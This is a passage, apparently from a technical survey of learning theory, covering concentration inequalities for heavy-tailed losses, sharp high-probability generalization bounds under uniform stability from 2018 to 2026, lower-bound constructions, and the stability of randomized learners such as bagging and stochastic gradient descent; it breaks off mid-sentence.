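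Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019) prove an exponential version of the Efron–Stein inequality that uses the exponential moments of the sum of squared changes, whereas the original uses only its mean. From it they derive exponential tail bounds on how far the training error and the leave-one-out estimate are from the true risk. They apply these bounds to ridge regression with unbounded labels and show how the tail of the labels affects stability. Such bounds require more than a finite L_q norm of the changes for a single q, because a variable with an exponential tail has finite moments of every order.

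Sub-Weibull distributions have tails of the form exp(−u^α), which are heavier than exponential when α is below 1. Li and Liu (2024), in *Concentration Inequalities for General Functions of Heavy-Tailed Random Variables*, cover these distributions and some with polynomial tails, provided the variance is finite. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, quote a bound by Li, Zhu and Liu for α ≤ 1 that shows the typical form. With k_i as the scale of the effect of input i, it is, up to constants,

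P(|f − Ef| > t) ≤ exp(−t²/Σk_i²) + exp(−(t/max k_i)^α).

The second term is roughly the probability that a single extreme input changes f by t. If every k_i is 1/n, the term equals exp(−(nt)^α). For α = 1/2, n = 10,000 and t = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

These tail conditions allow large effects only if they are extremely rare. Suppose n = 10,000 and replacing an input changes f by 1 with probability q, whatever the other inputs are, and otherwise has no effect. For this to count as a typical change of 3/n, q must be about 10 to the power of minus 2.4 million under Kontorovich's condition, and about 10⁻⁵³³ under Maurer and Pontil's. If only the second moment matters, q = 9 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough, because the root-mean-square change is √q.

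### Finite moments

Lei and colleagues assume only that one moment is finite. Replacing x_i by an independent draw x_i′ must change f by at most H_i(x_i, x_i′), and H_i must have a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2. Then

P(|f − Ef| > t) ≤ c₁ΣE H_i^p/t^p + 2 exp(−c₂t²/ΣE H_i²),

where c₁ = 3(1 + 2/p)^p and c₂ = 2/((p + 2)²e^p).

The proof truncates the martingale increments, as in the improvement on Kutin's weak theorem described earlier. The cutoff is pt/(p + 2), where t is the deviation. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some increment exceeds the cutoff is at most (1 + 2/p)^p ΣE H_i^p/t^p, which gives the polynomial term. The exponential moments of the remaining increments depend mainly on their variances, which gives the Gaussian term. Since H_i depends only on x_i and x_i′, its moments do not depend on the earlier inputs, so the bounds for successive increments can still be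 multiplied.

If each H_i is of order 1/n, the Gaussian term has the form exp(−Cnt²) for a constant C, and the polynomial term is of order n^(1−p)t^(−p). The polynomial term is the larger of the two once t exceeds a constant multiple of √(ln n/n).

It cannot be removed in general, as the average of n heavy-tailed variables shows. One variable of size nt is enough to move the average by t. If each variable exceeds u with probability u^(−p), the probability that at least one of the n variables exceeds nt is about n(nt)^(−p) = n^(1−p)t^(−p).

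Fuk and Nagaev proved inequalities of this kind for sums in 1971. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, also credit Li and Liu with an earlier result for general functions, which has the same combination of tails for p ≥ 2.

The theorem's constants make its bound loose at ordinary confidence levels. Suppose the labels in the average-label rule follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1. For p = 4 and n = 10,000, c₂ is only 0.001, and the 95% margin is 2.6. Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 0.13 and stays tighter until the failure probability falls to about one in 20,000. The theorem is more useful for showing how the tail depends on n and t than for computing a 95% bound.

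### What finite moments cost a learner

To bound the generalization gap, Lei and colleagues separate the two kinds of sensitivity that Kontorovich had combined. Replacing a training example z_i with z_i′ may change the loss at any test point by at most βH(z_i, z_i′). Moving the test point from z to z′ may change the loss of the learned predictor by at most β′G(z, z′). Both H and G must have a finite p-th moment. For the average-label rule, β = 1/n, β′ = 1, and H and G both equal |y − y′|.

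The conference slides by Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments* (2026), give the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- β‖H‖₁, which bounds the mean gap;
- (β‖H‖₂√n + β′‖G‖₂/√n)√ln(1/δ), the Gaussian part;
- (β‖H‖_p n^(1/p) + β′‖G‖_p n^(1/p − 1))δ^(−1/p), the polynomial part.

Here ‖H‖_p is the L_p norm of H. The test-point sensitivity β′ can stay constant, or even grow, if more slowly than √n, since it affects only one term of the training error at a time. But β must shrink faster than 1/√n, because the Gaussian part contains β√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff had the same restriction in 2002. For bounded losses it is no longer necessary, since the sharp bound in *Algorithmic Stability I* requires only that β tend to 0.

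The factor δ^(−1/p) makes the bound grow quickly as δ decreases. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00005, as in the earlier comparison of 1,000 settings, multiplies the polynomial part by 32 for p = 2 and by 5.6 for p = 4, but the Gaussian part by only 1.8. The polynomial part starts out smaller when p is large and β is of order 1/n, so the effect on the total may be modest at first, but the polynomial part eventually dominates as δ decreases.

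A second theorem covers 1 < p < 2, where the variance may be infinite. It bounds the tail by the probability that a single replacement has an effect of order t, plus a term that can be made to decay faster. For a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, this gives the correct rate of t⁻², while Markov's inequality gives only t^(−p) with p < 2.

Lei and colleagues tested the predicted polynomial tail on ridge regression with five features. The inputs were correlated normal variables, the true coefficients were all 1, and the regularization parameter was 1. Each regression error was the difference between two independent Pareto variables, whose probability of exceeding u falls as u^(−ν). They used ν = 2.2 and ν = 4.4 with sample sizes of 500 and 1,000, and estimated tail probabilities from 50,000 simulated draws. The loss is squared error, so its tail exponent is p = ν/2.

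They then divided the probability that the absolute gap exceeds t by the probability that it exceeds 1.5t. With a Gaussian tail, this ratio would keep growing with t. With a polynomial tail, it should settle at 1.5^p, which is 1.56 for ν = 2.2 and 2.44 for ν = 4.4. In the simulations, the ratio rose quickly and then levelled off near these values, though for ν = 4.4 it could overshoot before settling.

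This is good evidence for the polynomial tail but a weak test of the stability theorem. When ν = 2.2, p = 1.1, which is below the minimum of 2 that the generalization theorem requires. The stability condition, with β = ln n/n, also holds only with probability approaching 1, because the effect of one label depends on the rest of the sample.

A fixed predictor would also show nearly the same tail. A single extreme error ε adds about ε²/n to the training error, whether or not the learner uses that example, but its effect on the true error through the learned coefficients is only of order ε²/n². The simulations therefore mostly measure the sampling noise of the loss, and the theorem's β terms have little effect on the results.

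### A light upper tail with infinite variance

A training error far below the true error is much more dangerous for a learner than one far above it. For a fixed predictor with nonnegative losses, these two deviations have very different probabilities, because one extreme loss can push the average loss far above its mean, but the average can fall far below its mean only if many losses are unusually small at once.

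Eshima and colleagues extend this observation to general functions of independent inputs. Let D_k be the amount by which f could rise if only input k changed. Take the mean of D_k^p over input k, with the others fixed, and add these means over all n inputs. If the sum is at most V for all values of the inputs, for some p between 1 and 2, with 2 included, then

P(f − Ef ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) t^(p/(p−1))/V^(1/(p−1))).

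For p = 2, this is the Gaussian bound exp(−t²/(2V)). Under the assumption, f is bounded above, but its lower tail can be heavy enough to make the variance infinite, as when f is the negative of the average of n Pareto variables with ν = 2.

The proof starts from the inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p for every u ≥ 0. With u = λD_k, this inequality bounds the exponential moment of f as input k varies, using only the p-th moment of D_k. Eshima and colleagues combine the n inputs by proving that ln E exp(λ(f − Ef)) is at most the largest possible sum of the corresponding one-input quantities. The logarithm is therefore at most Vλ^p/p, and λ = (t/V)^(1/(p−1)) minimizes the exponent −λt + Vλ^p/p.

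They apply the result to the largest gap over a class of predictors. Changing example k can raise this gap by at most 1/n times some predictor's loss on that example, since the loss cannot fall below 0. If the mean p-th power of the loss is at most A for every predictor in the class, V is at most A/n^(p−1). With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's true error is then at most its training error plus 2R, where R is the Rademacher average, plus

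A^(1/p)(p ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p).

For p = 1.5, A = 1 and n = 10,000, this last term is 0.097 at δ = 0.05 and 0.16 at δ = 10^(−6). A factor of δ^(−1/p) would have grown more than 1,300-fold between the two. Infinite variance slows the rate instead, which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5 and n^(−1/2) for p = 2.

Eshima and colleagues show that, for averages of variables with an upper limit, their bound is strictly smaller at every t than the one they derive from Lei and colleagues' theorem. They also apply their bound to the median-of-means estimator, which splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages.

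They list stability bounds for heavy-tailed losses as a promising application, but the theorem requires f to have an upper limit, which is an obstacle for such losses. In the average-label rule, if every training label equals a large number v, the training error is 0 and the true error is close to v. Since v can be arbitrarily large, the gap between the two errors has no upper limit, and the theorem does not apply.

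### Effects that depend on another input

Birrell (2026), in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, partly relaxes the requirement that a bound on one input's effect hold for all values of the other inputs. The inputs come in groups, each with one training example and several auxiliary random variables. The bound on an auxiliary variable's effect may depend on the training example in its group, and it may grow without limit as that example varies.

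This suits score-based generative models, which learn to remove random noise from data, because the trainer can generate many noise values for each training example. As the number of noise values grows, the error bound approaches the bound that would hold if the noise were averaged out exactly. The bound can then be tighter if the data lie near a low-dimensional set, even though the noise does not lie near one. For bounded differences, McDiarmid's original inequality still has better constants.

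The table compares the conditions and tails, leaving out constants.

| Work | Condition on the effect of one input | Tail at deviation t | Infinite variance allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontorovich | tail no heavier than normal | Gaussian | no |
| Maurer and Pontil | exponential tail, for all values of the other inputs | Gaussian, then exponential | no |
| Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári | L_q norms over the whole sample | exponential | no |
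| Li and Liu | sub-Weibull or polynomial tail with finite variance | Gaussian, then as heavy as the effects | no |
| Lei and colleagues, p ≥ 2 | finite p-th moment | Gaussian, then t^(−p) | no |
| Lei and colleagues, 1 < p < 2 | finite p-th moment | polynomial | yes |
| Eshima and colleagues, 1 < p ≤ 2 | possible rise in f has a finite p-th moment, for all values of the other inputs | exp(−t^(p/(p−1))), above the mean only | yes, for p < 2 |
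| Birrell | finite exponential moments, which may depend on one other input | exponential or lighter | no |

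## The exact strength of uniform stability, 2018 to 2026

For bounded losses, the requirement that β shrink faster than 1/√n comes from the method of proof, not from uniform stability. Between 2018 and 2026, a series of papers reduced the stability term from β√(n ln(1/δ)) to β ln(1/δ) and then proved that only the constants can be improved further.

### Where the direct argument loses

Replacing one training example can change the loss at every other example by up to β. McDiarmid's inequality allows for all these changes to have the same sign for each of the n replacements. In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) rewrote the generalization gap to show how much these changes cancel.

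Let S^(i) be the sample S with a fresh example z_i′ in place of z_i, and define

g_i(S) = E[err(h_{S^(i)}) − ℓ(h_{S^(i)}, z_i)],

where the mean is over z_i′ only. The predictor h_{S^(i)} did not train on z_i, so z_i serves as a fresh test example for it. If the other examples stay fixed, the mean of g_i over z_i is therefore zero. Replacing another example z_j changes the true error and the loss at z_i by at most β each, so it changes g_i by at most 2β. Putting z_i back into the sample also changes each of these quantities by at most β, so gen(S) is within 2β of the average of g_1, …, g_n.

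Each g_i depends mainly on its own example and only weakly on the others, and this makes the functions nearly uncorrelated. For i ≠ j,

E[g_i(S)g_j(S)] = E[(g_i(S) − g_i(S^(j)))(g_j(S) − g_j(S^(i)))].

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives four products. Three of them have mean zero, because averaging one function over its own example while the other stays fixed gives zero. Each bracket is at most 2β in absolute value, so the mean of g_i g_j is at most 4β². The mean square of the average of the g_i is then at most 4β² + M²/n.

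For β = 0.01, M = 1 and n = 10,000, this limits the root-mean-square gap to 0.042. The constants in McDiarmid's inequality limit the standard deviation only to 1.0. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument would give the same bound if the interacting parts of all n functions were copies of a single random variable.

### From √n to a logarithm

Feldman and Vondrak had already found a second-moment bound of this kind in 2018. For M = 1, they proved that the mean of gen(S)² is at most 16β² + 2/n. They also proved an exponential bound:

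P(gen(S) ≥ 8√((2β + 1/n) ln(8/δ))) ≤ δ.

In their proof, Feldman and Vondrak consider running the learning rule on many independent samples. If the gap exceeds t with probability δ, the largest of 1/δ independent gaps exceeds t with probability at least 0.63, so a bound on the mean of the largest gap also limits t. To get that bound, they select a run at random, giving runs with larger gaps a higher probability. The selection method comes from differential privacy, the theory of algorithms whose output distribution hardly depends on any one person's data. Because the selection method and the learning rule are both stable, the selected run has a small gap on average.

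Let ε measure how strongly the selection favours large gaps. The selected run's mean gap is then of order ε + β, and it is smaller than the largest gap by an amount of order (2β + 1/n) ln(1/δ)/ε. Choosing ε to balance these two quantities gives the square root in the theorem.

This helps with the regularized convex problem described earlier, where the penalty adds λ to the error and β is 1/(λn). Up to constants and confidence factors, balancing λ against the 2002 bound's 1/(λ√n) gives an error n^(−1/4) above the best possible, or 0.1 for n = 10,000. The 2018 bound replaces 1/(λ√n) with 1/√(λn), which reduces this excess to n^(−1/3), or 0.046. The mean error is only of order n^(−1/2), or 0.01.

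Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, nearly closed this gap. Their stability term is β ln n ln(n/δ), times an unspecified constant. For the convex problem with λ = (ln n)/√n, this bound implies that the error exceeds the best possible by at most order ln(n/δ)/√n, which proves a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. It also gives nearly optimal bounds for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, where β grows with the sum of the step sizes and the mean error is again lowest when β is about 1/√n.

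The 2019 proof bounds the gap using a smaller set of k examples. For M = 1, the 2002 argument then gives β√k + 1/√k. This is smallest at k = 1/β, or 100 examples when β = 0.01, where it equals 2√β. This step alone recovers the 2018 rate.

Feldman and Vondrák improve the bound by subtracting the mean from the function they are bounding and clamping the remainder to a narrower range, which then replaces M. They repeat this about log n times. The full argument is delicate because the clamping has to preserve β without shifting the mean.

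Bousquet and colleagues replaced the clamping with a shorter calculation and reduced the term to β ln n ln(1/δ). They group the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n. At block size k, they average each g_i over the other examples in its block. Doubling the block size averages g_i over k more examples. Each of these examples can change g_i by at most 2β, so the L_p norm of the change from averaging over them is of order β√(pk).

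If everything outside a block of size k stays fixed, the changes for its k functions are independent and have mean zero, so their sum has an L_p norm of order √(pk) × β√(pk) = pkβ. Adding the n/k blocks gives a total of order pnβ, regardless of k. Each of the log₂ n doublings contributes this much, which produces the logarithm.

By Markov's inequality, a random quantity exceeds e times its L_p norm with probability at most e^(−p), so an L_p bound gives a tail bound. Setting p = ln(1/δ) and dividing by n gives the stated stability term.

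### Removing the last logarithm

Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor ln n was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed in August 2026 that it is not. For every p ≥ 2,

‖gen(S)‖_p ≤ 33pβ + M√(2p/n).

Their proof first splits each g_i into its mean given z_i and a remainder h_i. These means are independent, have mean zero and are at most M in absolute value, so the L_p norm of their sum is at most M√(2pn), much as it would be for a predictor fixed in advance. Each h_i averages to zero over z_i when the other examples are fixed, and over the other examples when z_i is fixed. The remaining task is to bound F = Σh_i.

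Suppose for now that each example is a fair random sign ε_i. Because h_i has mean zero over ε_i, it equals ε_i q_i, where q_i depends only on the other signs. By the second condition, q_i has mean zero. Flipping any one of the other signs changes q_i by at most 2β, so |q_i| is at most (n − 1)β.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the mean of exp(t|F|) by a constant for t = c/(2nβ), with c about 0.13. The L_p norm of F is then at most a constant times p/t, which is of order pnβ. Since every th_i is small, the inequality e^x ≤ √(1 + 2x) e^(4x²) gives

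exp(tF) ≤ √(Π(1 + 2th_i)) × exp(4t²Σq_i²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is enough to bound the mean square of each factor. The second factor is manageable because the square root of Σq_i² has mean at most nβ and, by McDiarmid's inequality, rarely exceeds its mean by more than a few multiples of nβ.

The square of the first factor is Π(1 + ε_i a_i), where a_i = 2tq_i. If the a_i were constants, the product's mean would be 1. But they depend on the signs, so Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen turn the mean into a counting problem. They draw independent numbers u_i, uniform between −1 and 1, and map each vector of signs x to the vector whose i-th sign is positive if u_i ≤ a_i(x) and negative otherwise. The probability that this map leaves x unchanged is the product of the factors (1 + x_i a_i(x))/2. Summing this probability over all 2ⁿ vectors shows that the mean of Π(1 + ε_i a_i) equals the mean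 number of fixed points of the map.

Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s signs. For y to be a fixed point too, u_i must fall between a_i(x) and a_i(y) at each of those s positions. These two numbers differ by at most 2c(s − 1)/n, so the probability is at most of order (constant × s/n)^s. There are at most (en/s)^s such vectors y. The powers of n and s cancel, so summing over s gives a geometric series whose sum does not depend on n. The mean number of fixed points is at most about 6.4 for any sample size, so no logarithm appears.

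To extend this to ordinary examples, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen pair each z_i with an independent copy and flip a fair coin to choose which of the two enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, the sample depends only on n signs. They replace h_i with half the difference between its values for the two members of pair i, which changes sign when the i-th coin is reversed. This introduces a factor of 2. For fixed pairs, the mean of the difference over the other coins may not be zero, but by McDiarmid's inequality these means add only a term of order pnβ.

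### A learner that attains the bound

Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu showed in 2020 that a uniformly stable rule can have a gap of order β + M/√n with constant probability. Their result left open whether β must be multiplied by ln(1/δ) when the failure probability δ is small.

An obvious attempt to get a gap of order βp between the training error and the mean loss on a fresh example uses fair random signs x_i with sum T as the examples. The loss at x is a constant minus βTx. Replacing one sign changes T by at most 2, so the rule's stability is of order β. The mean loss on a fresh example is the constant, and the training error is lower by βT²/n. With probability around e^(−p), T reaches order √(np), and the gap is then of order βp.

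But at that point the loss moves by βT, which is of order β√(np). This exceeds the allowed range M once p is above about M²/(β²n), which is also where βp overtakes the sampling term M√(p/n). For β = 0.001, M = 1 and n = 10,000, this threshold is p = 100. Clipping the loss to its range therefore removes the only part of the tail the construction was meant to demonstrate. Bousquet and colleagues had used the same quadratic to show that their inequality for the g_i was sharp up to the logarithm, but their functions can be as large as order nβ, too large to come from a bounded loss.

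*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) avoids this problem. In the quadratic example, the gap is the product of an amplitude of β√(np) and a training average of √(p/n). The new construction uses an amplitude of order βp and a training average of at least 1/4. The product is still of order βp, but the amplitude stays within the loss range as long as the gap does.

The training average of a single random sign reaches 1/4 with probability at most e^(−n/32). Each example therefore carries a huge number of independent random signs, or features. For a given p, there are enough features that at least one feature's average reaches 1/4 with probability about e^(−p/2), up to a constant.

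The learner gives a feature zero amplitude until its sum over the training sample comes within p/8 of the threshold. The amplitude then rises by β/2 for each unit of the sum, up to a maximum of βp/16. Replacing one example changes each feature's sum by at most 2, so it changes each amplitude by at most β, no matter how many features there are.

Adding up all the features' contributions could still exceed the loss range. Dewasurendra instead subtracts a quarter of

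H(x) = max_j a_j x_j − max_j(−a_j x_j)

from the loss, where a_j is the amplitude of feature j and x_j is its sign. H is at most twice the largest amplitude. It reverses sign when x does, so its mean on a fresh example is zero. When only one feature has a nonzero amplitude a, H equals a times that feature's sign. The training average of H is then at least a/4, which puts the training error below the true error by an amount of order βp.

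To cover all p with a single rule, Dewasurendra divides the features into groups designed for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on. When one feature in a group crosses its threshold, the features in smaller groups have at most a quarter of its amplitude, and those in larger groups are very likely inactive. A separate random sign, which the learner ignores, supplies ordinary sampling noise, and a small memorized component gives a gap of order β at moderate confidence. For large n and all p from 1 to a constant times n, the result is

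P(gen(S) ≥ c min{M, βp + M√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p),

where c is a universal constant.

For n = 10,000, the construction needs about 10¹³⁶ features. Dewasurendra does not claim that every such example must be this large. In November 2026, *Algorithmic Stability I* gave another construction with at most 2ⁿ distinct examples. It is valid for every n and every p ≥ 1, with c = 1/256, and makes the linear growth in p easier to see. The learner responds to a feature when more than three-quarters of the training examples have it. Over the range the proof uses, each further example with the feature reduces the probability by at most a factor of 8 and adds β/2 to the amplitude. A probability of e^(−p) therefore allows an amplitude proportional to βp.

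Together, the upper and lower bounds show that the largest possible gap at probability e^(−p) is, up to constants,

min{M, βp + M√(p/n)}.

The stability term exceeds the sampling term when p > M²/(β²n). With M = 1, this means p > n if β = 1/n, and p > 1 if β = 1/√n. The law also implies the 2018 rate, since the smaller of M and βp is at most √(βMp).

Dewasurendra concludes that an analysis that uses only β and M must keep the term β ln(1/δ). A better guarantee for a particular rule must also use other information, such as the curvature of its loss or a low-dimensional representation.

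### What the constants give

The 2026 bounds have the right form but large constants. The tail bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|gen(S)| ≤ e[33β ln(e²/δ) + M√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)].

*Algorithmic Stability I* gives

|gen(S)| ≤ 84β ln(e²/δ) + 2√(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4M ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the learned predictor's loss on a fresh example. V is never above M²/4, and it is much smaller when the true error is low.

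The table gives the resulting 95% margins for M = 1 and V = 1/4. The row for Bousquet and colleagues uses a tail bound derived from their L_p bound by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's method. All the bounds cover both directions except the 2018 bound, which covers only gaps above zero. The last row applies Chebyshev's inequality to the second-moment bound in *Algorithmic Stability I*, which limits the L₂ norm of the gap to 2β + √(4β² + V/n).

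| Bound | Stability term | β = 1/√n, n = 10,000 | β = 1/√n, n = 10⁸ | β = 1/n, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | β√(n ln(1/δ)) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.041 |
| Feldman and Vondrak | √(βM ln(1/δ)) | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | β ln n ln(1/δ) | 65 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | β ln(1/δ) | 4.6 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| *Algorithmic Stability I* | β ln(1/δ) | 4.2 | 0.042 | 0.066 |
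| Second moment with Chebyshev | β/√δ | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.023 |

At β = 1/√n, the 2002 bound stays near 2.7 however large the sample is. The August 2026 bound falls as 1/√n, but doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 209,000. At n = 10,000, the 2002 bound is smaller than both 2026 tail bounds for every β.

Some of the loss is easy to recover. The proof uses ln(e²/δ) to ensure that p ≥ 2 for every δ. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is already 3.0, so the proof can use it instead, which lowers the August margin at n = 10⁸ from 0.046 to 0.028.

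At 95% confidence, the second-moment bound is the smallest in the table in all three cases. For β = 1/√n, the November tail bound is smaller only when δ is below about one in 75,000. For the same β, the best possible 95% margin is between about 0.98/√n, the margin for a fixed predictor that is wrong half the time, and about 18/√n, the limit given by the second-moment bound.

### Faster rates and gradients

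The same methods improve bounds on excess risk, the amount by which the learned predictor's true error exceeds the lowest in the class. Suppose each example's loss is λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz in the parameters. The mean excess risk of ERM is then of order L²/(λn), and Markov's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ but is larger by a factor of 1/δ. Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy replaced that factor with ln n ln(1/δ) in 2021. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the ln n and bounds the excess risk by 1310L² ln(e²/δ)/(λn).

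The rate is 1/n rather than 1/√n because, under strong convexity, a predictor with nearly the lowest true error has nearly the same parameters as the best one. The difference between their losses then has a small variance, so the sampling noise shrinks along with the excess risk. The constant is again large. For L = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6,500/n, so it reaches 0.1 at about 65,000 examples.

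*Algorithmic Stability I* also extends the concentration inequality from numbers to vectors, with constants that do not depend on the dimension. The vector version bounds the difference between the mean gradient of the loss on fresh data and the mean gradient on the training sample. In nonconvex problems, training may find only a point where the training gradient is small, and the bound then limits the gradient of the true error at that point. If replacing one training example changes the gradient at any test point by at most β, the stability term is again of order β ln(1/δ).

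The extension also allows a different limit β_i for each position in the sample and replaces β with the root mean square of these limits. For example, if 100 of 10,000 positions have a limit of 0.1 and the rest have a limit of 0, the root mean square is 0.01. This does not improve the bound for a rule that ignores the order of its examples, because all its positions have the same limit.

### Stability outside a small set

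All these upper bounds assume that replacing one example in any sample changes any loss by at most β. The August proof uses this assumption to bound |q_i| by changing the other signs one at a time, and a single bad sample along the way could invalidate the bound. Bousquet and colleagues remark that extending their results to stability on average would take more work. Wu and Nichani's bound for almost-everywhere stability already uses techniques from this line of work.

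The second-moment argument does extend easily. Suppose a rule has weak hypothesis stability, so that a random replacement changes the loss at some test point by more than β with probability at most η. Each bracket in the formula for E[g_i(S)g_j(S)] then has a mean square of at most 4β² + 4M²η, and so does the difference between the gap and the average of the g_i. It follows that

‖gen(S)‖₂ ≤ 4√(β² + M²η) + M/√n.

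In this bound, η is not multiplied by n. For β = 0.01, M = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 10⁻⁴, Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.30. CV stability alone gives a bound of the same form with larger constants.

The sharp exponential tail also holds under a condition like the one in Combes's inequality. Let G be a set of samples with probability 1 − η. Suppose that whenever two samples in G differ in m examples, their predictors' losses differ by at most mβ at every test point. Applying Combes's extension argument to the loss at each test point, and capping the result at M, gives a new loss that equals the actual one when S is in G. The new loss changes by at most β when one example in any sample is replaced.

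*Algorithmic Stability I* states its bound for any suitably measurable function of a sample and a test point, so it covers this new loss even if no predictor produces it. On G, the new loss has the same gap as the original rule, so the November bound holds for the original rule with failure probability δ + η. The bound needs no correction for the mean because it limits the gap itself, not the gap's distance from its mean.

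Like Combes's condition, this condition does not follow from weak stability. The two 2026 upper-bound papers and Dewasurendra leave open whether weak hypothesis stability or CV stability is enough for a tail of order β ln(1/δ) with a small additional term for η. The lower bound still applies under weak stability, because a uniformly stable rule is also weakly stable with η = 0. Weak stability therefore cannot guarantee a smaller gap than the law above allows.

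## Obtaining and testing high-probability stability, 2005 to 2026

Kutin and Niyogi's tail bound requires η to be exponentially small, and η depends on the unknown distribution. One can prove a bound on η for simple rules such as nearest neighbours, but most rules in use are more complicated, and many also make random choices during training.

### Rules that use random numbers

A neural network usually starts from random weights, and bagging trains a rule on many random subsamples and averages the predictions. Elisseeff and colleagues treat such randomized algorithms as functions of the sample and a random seed independent of the sample. They compare two samples by training on both with the same seed. Their version of uniform stability bounds only the change in the loss averaged over seeds.

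This makes small values of β possible even for filters that output labels. If a filter computes a stable score between 0 and 1 and labels a message as spam with that probability, its mean loss changes by no more than the score does.

A bound for one particular run needs a second condition. Suppose the seed consists of T independent parts, and changing one part changes the loss at any point by at most ρ. In terms of replacements, the bound is then

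err ≤ err_S + β + (2nβ + M)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρ√(2T ln(2/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the seed. The last term comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality a second time, to the seed with the sample held fixed. If the filter draws a single random number that can reverse its labels, then T = 1 and ρ = 1, and this term is 2.7 at 95% confidence. In bagging with T bags, each bag contributes 1/T of the average. For predictions between 0 and 1 and a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, ρ is 1/T. The term is then 0.27 for 100 bags and 0.027 for 10,000.

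Replacing an example has no effect on the bags that omit it. If each bag holds m of the n examples, and the underlying rule has stability β_m on samples of size m, the bagged rule has stability at most (m/n)β_m. When β_m = λ/m, this bound is λ/n, the same as training once on the whole sample would give. Elisseeff and colleagues therefore could not show that bagging improves a rule that is already stable. They note that Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging, had found no improvement for nearest-neighbour rules in experiments.

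### Two runs of stochastic gradient descent

Most neural-network training is based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t, SGD picks a training example and moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss on that example, by a distance proportional to the step size a_t. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer bounded its stability in 2016 by comparing two runs whose samples differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and pick examples from the same positions in their samples, in the same order.

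Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient has length at most L, and the gradient changes by at most s times any change in the weights. At most steps, both runs use the same example. Let w and w′ be the current weights of the two runs, and g and g′ the gradients there. After a step of size a, the squared distance between the runs is

‖w − w′‖² − 2a(g − g′)·(w − w′) + a²‖g − g′‖².

For a convex loss with this smoothness, (g − g′)·(w − w′) is at least ‖g − g′‖²/s, so the distance cannot grow when both runs use the same example and a ≤ 2/s. When the runs reach the replaced example, the distance can grow by at most 2a_tL, because each run moves by at most a_tL.

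The final distance is at most 2L times the sum of the step sizes at which SGD picked that example, and multiplying by L again bounds the change in any loss. Each example has probability 1/n of being picked at each step, so averaging over the picks gives

β ≤ (2L²/n)Σa_t,

the form in which Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, restate the result. For L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 10,000 examples, β is 0.02.

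In a run with 10,000 random picks, SGD will more likely than not pick some example at least seven times, and the limit for that example is 0.14. But the bound in *Algorithmic Stability I* depends only on the root mean square of the limits for all examples, which is about 0.028 here. If SGD instead visits every example exactly once, in any order, each limit is 0.02. The paper's constants still make the tail bound vacuous at this sample size.

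Without convexity, step t on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + sa_t. Over the whole run, the factor can reach exp(sΣa_t), which is e¹⁰⁰ in the earlier example if s = 1, so useful bounds need step sizes that shrink quickly. Yuan and Li, in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, quote a β of order √T/n for T steps with step sizes of order 1/t. They add that ρ can stay constant in this case, which makes the last term of Elisseeff and colleagues' bound useless.

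Gradients can also have heavy tails. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the gradient noise has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2. They bound the mean distance between the gradients of the true error and the training error by

4β + C_pσ_p n^(−(p−1)/p).

Here β is the root-mean-square change in a gradient after a replacement, σ_p bounds the L_p norm of the noise, and C_p lies between 1 and 3. For n = 10,000, the second term is 0.01σ_p when p = 2 and 0.11σ_p when p = 1.5. The bound applies to versions of SGD that shorten long gradients or rescale all gradients to the same length. It controls only the mean, so it gives no exponential tail bound.

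### From the average run to a particular run

Exceptional seeds weaken the bound much less than exceptional samples do. Suppose a rule is uniformly stable for every seed outside a set of probability η. The seed is independent of the sample, so fixing a good seed leaves the examples independent, and the sharp uniform-stability bound still applies. The total failure probability is δ + η, with no factor of n and no division by a small number. Yuan and Li quote such a result for SGD with a constant step size, with η = n exp(−n/2). They could not tell whether a similar condition holds for the shrinking step sizes used in practice.

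They therefore assume less. For every pair of samples that differ in one example, and every test point, the mean square of the change in loss over seeds must be at most β². With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the mean of |gen| over seeds is then at most a constant times

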